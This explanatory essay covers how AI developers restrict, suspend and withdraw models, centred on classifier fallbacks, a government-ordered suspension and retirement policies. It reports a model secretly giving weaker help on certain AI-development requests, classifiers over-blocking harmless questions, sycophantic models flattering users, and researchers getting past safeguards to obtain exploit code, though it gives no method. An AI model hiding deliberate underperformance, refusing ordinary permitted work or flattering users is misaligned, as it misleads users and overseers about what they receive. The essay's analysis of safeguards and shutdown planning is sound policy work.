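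Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had limits on its functions from the start. The same underlying model powers Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations, and added safeguards to Fable 5 so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

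Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5, along with anything else the model reads, such as files and search results. If a classifier flags the request as related to cybersecurity or biology, for instance, a less capable Claude model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

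This resembles an operational design domain with a fallback outside it, except that a car can compare its position with a map, while a classifier can only estimate what a request is for. The fallback, Opus 4.8, is safer than Fable 5 because it can give an attacker less help, though it is no more reliable. A student with an innocent biology question also gets the less capable model.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. At launch, the classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

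False alarms like this are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags about 20,000 harmless requests, so only about one in 200 flagged requests is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches fell by about 85% after an August update. If false alarms in the example fell by the same percentage and the classifier still caught 99 harmful requests, about one in 31 flagged requests would be harmful. The company says the alternative to starting with such a broad restriction was to delay the release by weeks or months.

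One of Fable 5's restrictions was initially hidden from users. When the model detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, it gave less effective help. AI researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Hiding a limit makes it harder for people to learn which wordings avoid it, but users who don't know about it may trust a deliberately weakened answer, and they cannot report a restriction applied to them by mistake.

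### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the models' return on July 1, although Mythos 5 was at first available only to some organisations. If a developer cannot identify its users, a shutdown may be the only limit it can apply quickly.

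The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not be a reason for "recalling a commercial model", because by that standard nobody could release new models.

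The two sides also disagree about what happened beforehand. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter who say that government agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity (*They screwed us*, 2026).

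If other models offered the same help, the shutdown removed little danger. The best argument for it is that nobody could be sure of this on June 12, and that one successful bypass may lead to worse ones. But the shutdown also hurt security. A letter from technology leaders, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, complained that it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could use those instead.

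Anthropic used the pause to train a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The episode therefore ended with an adaptation and a tighter restriction.

Limiting users is easier before a release than after it. The US government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and limited who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

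### Customers, attachment and money

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. They want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers and to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model. But businesses that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up the switch to a weaker model themselves, and until they do, blocked requests get no answer.

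Developers can spare these businesses disruption by removing a model from the chatbot app while keeping it available through the API. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes this as the kind of retirement most people notice, but says it often isn't a real one. If the developer is removing the model because it is dangerous, however, people can still use it through other companies' products.

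Individual users can also become attached to a model. OpenAI meant to retire GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it for another six months. It now plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes users who call it the last great writing model or the only one they can use for cybersecurity research. Some of these complaints are about lost abilities, which developers should take seriously. Complaints about losing a sycophantic model are harder to interpret, because sycophancy itself makes people like the model, and the users most at risk from its flattery may be among those most opposed to losing it.

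Commercial pressure usually discourages companies from withdrawing a model, because they lose revenue and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues regard this as a reason for industry standards or regulation. But old models use computing power that could run new ones, which is why OpenAI says it generally retires models that are two generations old. A company can therefore be quick to retire a harmless old model but slow to withdraw a new one that is causing harm.

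### Weights that nobody can call back

All these responses depend on the developer controlling access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with downloadable weights from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The people with the most reason to keep a faulty version will keep it even if the developer publishes a corrected one. Stolen or leaked weights are just as hard to recover.

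Some control remains over large-scale use. Most big AI services, including those based on open models, run in cloud companies' data centres. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could detect a harmful service, help identify who runs it and shut it down. They could not do this for a copy running on someone's own computer.

For customers, the same fact is an advantage. Kilo, which sells a coding tool that works with many models, points out that no government order can take away a file on a customer's own disk. A hospital or security team with its own copy of the model would not have been interrupted in June 2026. But it would have to notice for itself if the model became unsafe for its work, and find its own replacement.

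### What developers promise

After these events, OpenAI and Anthropic made commitments that are more specific about releasing models than about withdrawing them. In 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour, but it did not set a level of harm at which it would remove a model already in use.

Anthropic has proposed that the industry score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, such as a method that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which could mean a new classifier or a complete shutdown. It also promises to tell the government about significant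 bypasses and to let officials test the new safeguards.

A promise to act quickly is useful, but customers also need to know what the action might be so they can prepare. ZURB complains that nobody will disclose the plan for shutting down a model that acts against its maker, including what the company would cut off and when the model would go fully offline. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could exploit a detailed plan. A developer could still publish who has authority to stop a model, what customers would get instead, and what evidence it would require before switching the model back on. In the EU, the Commission can now request a withdrawal regardless of what the company has promised.
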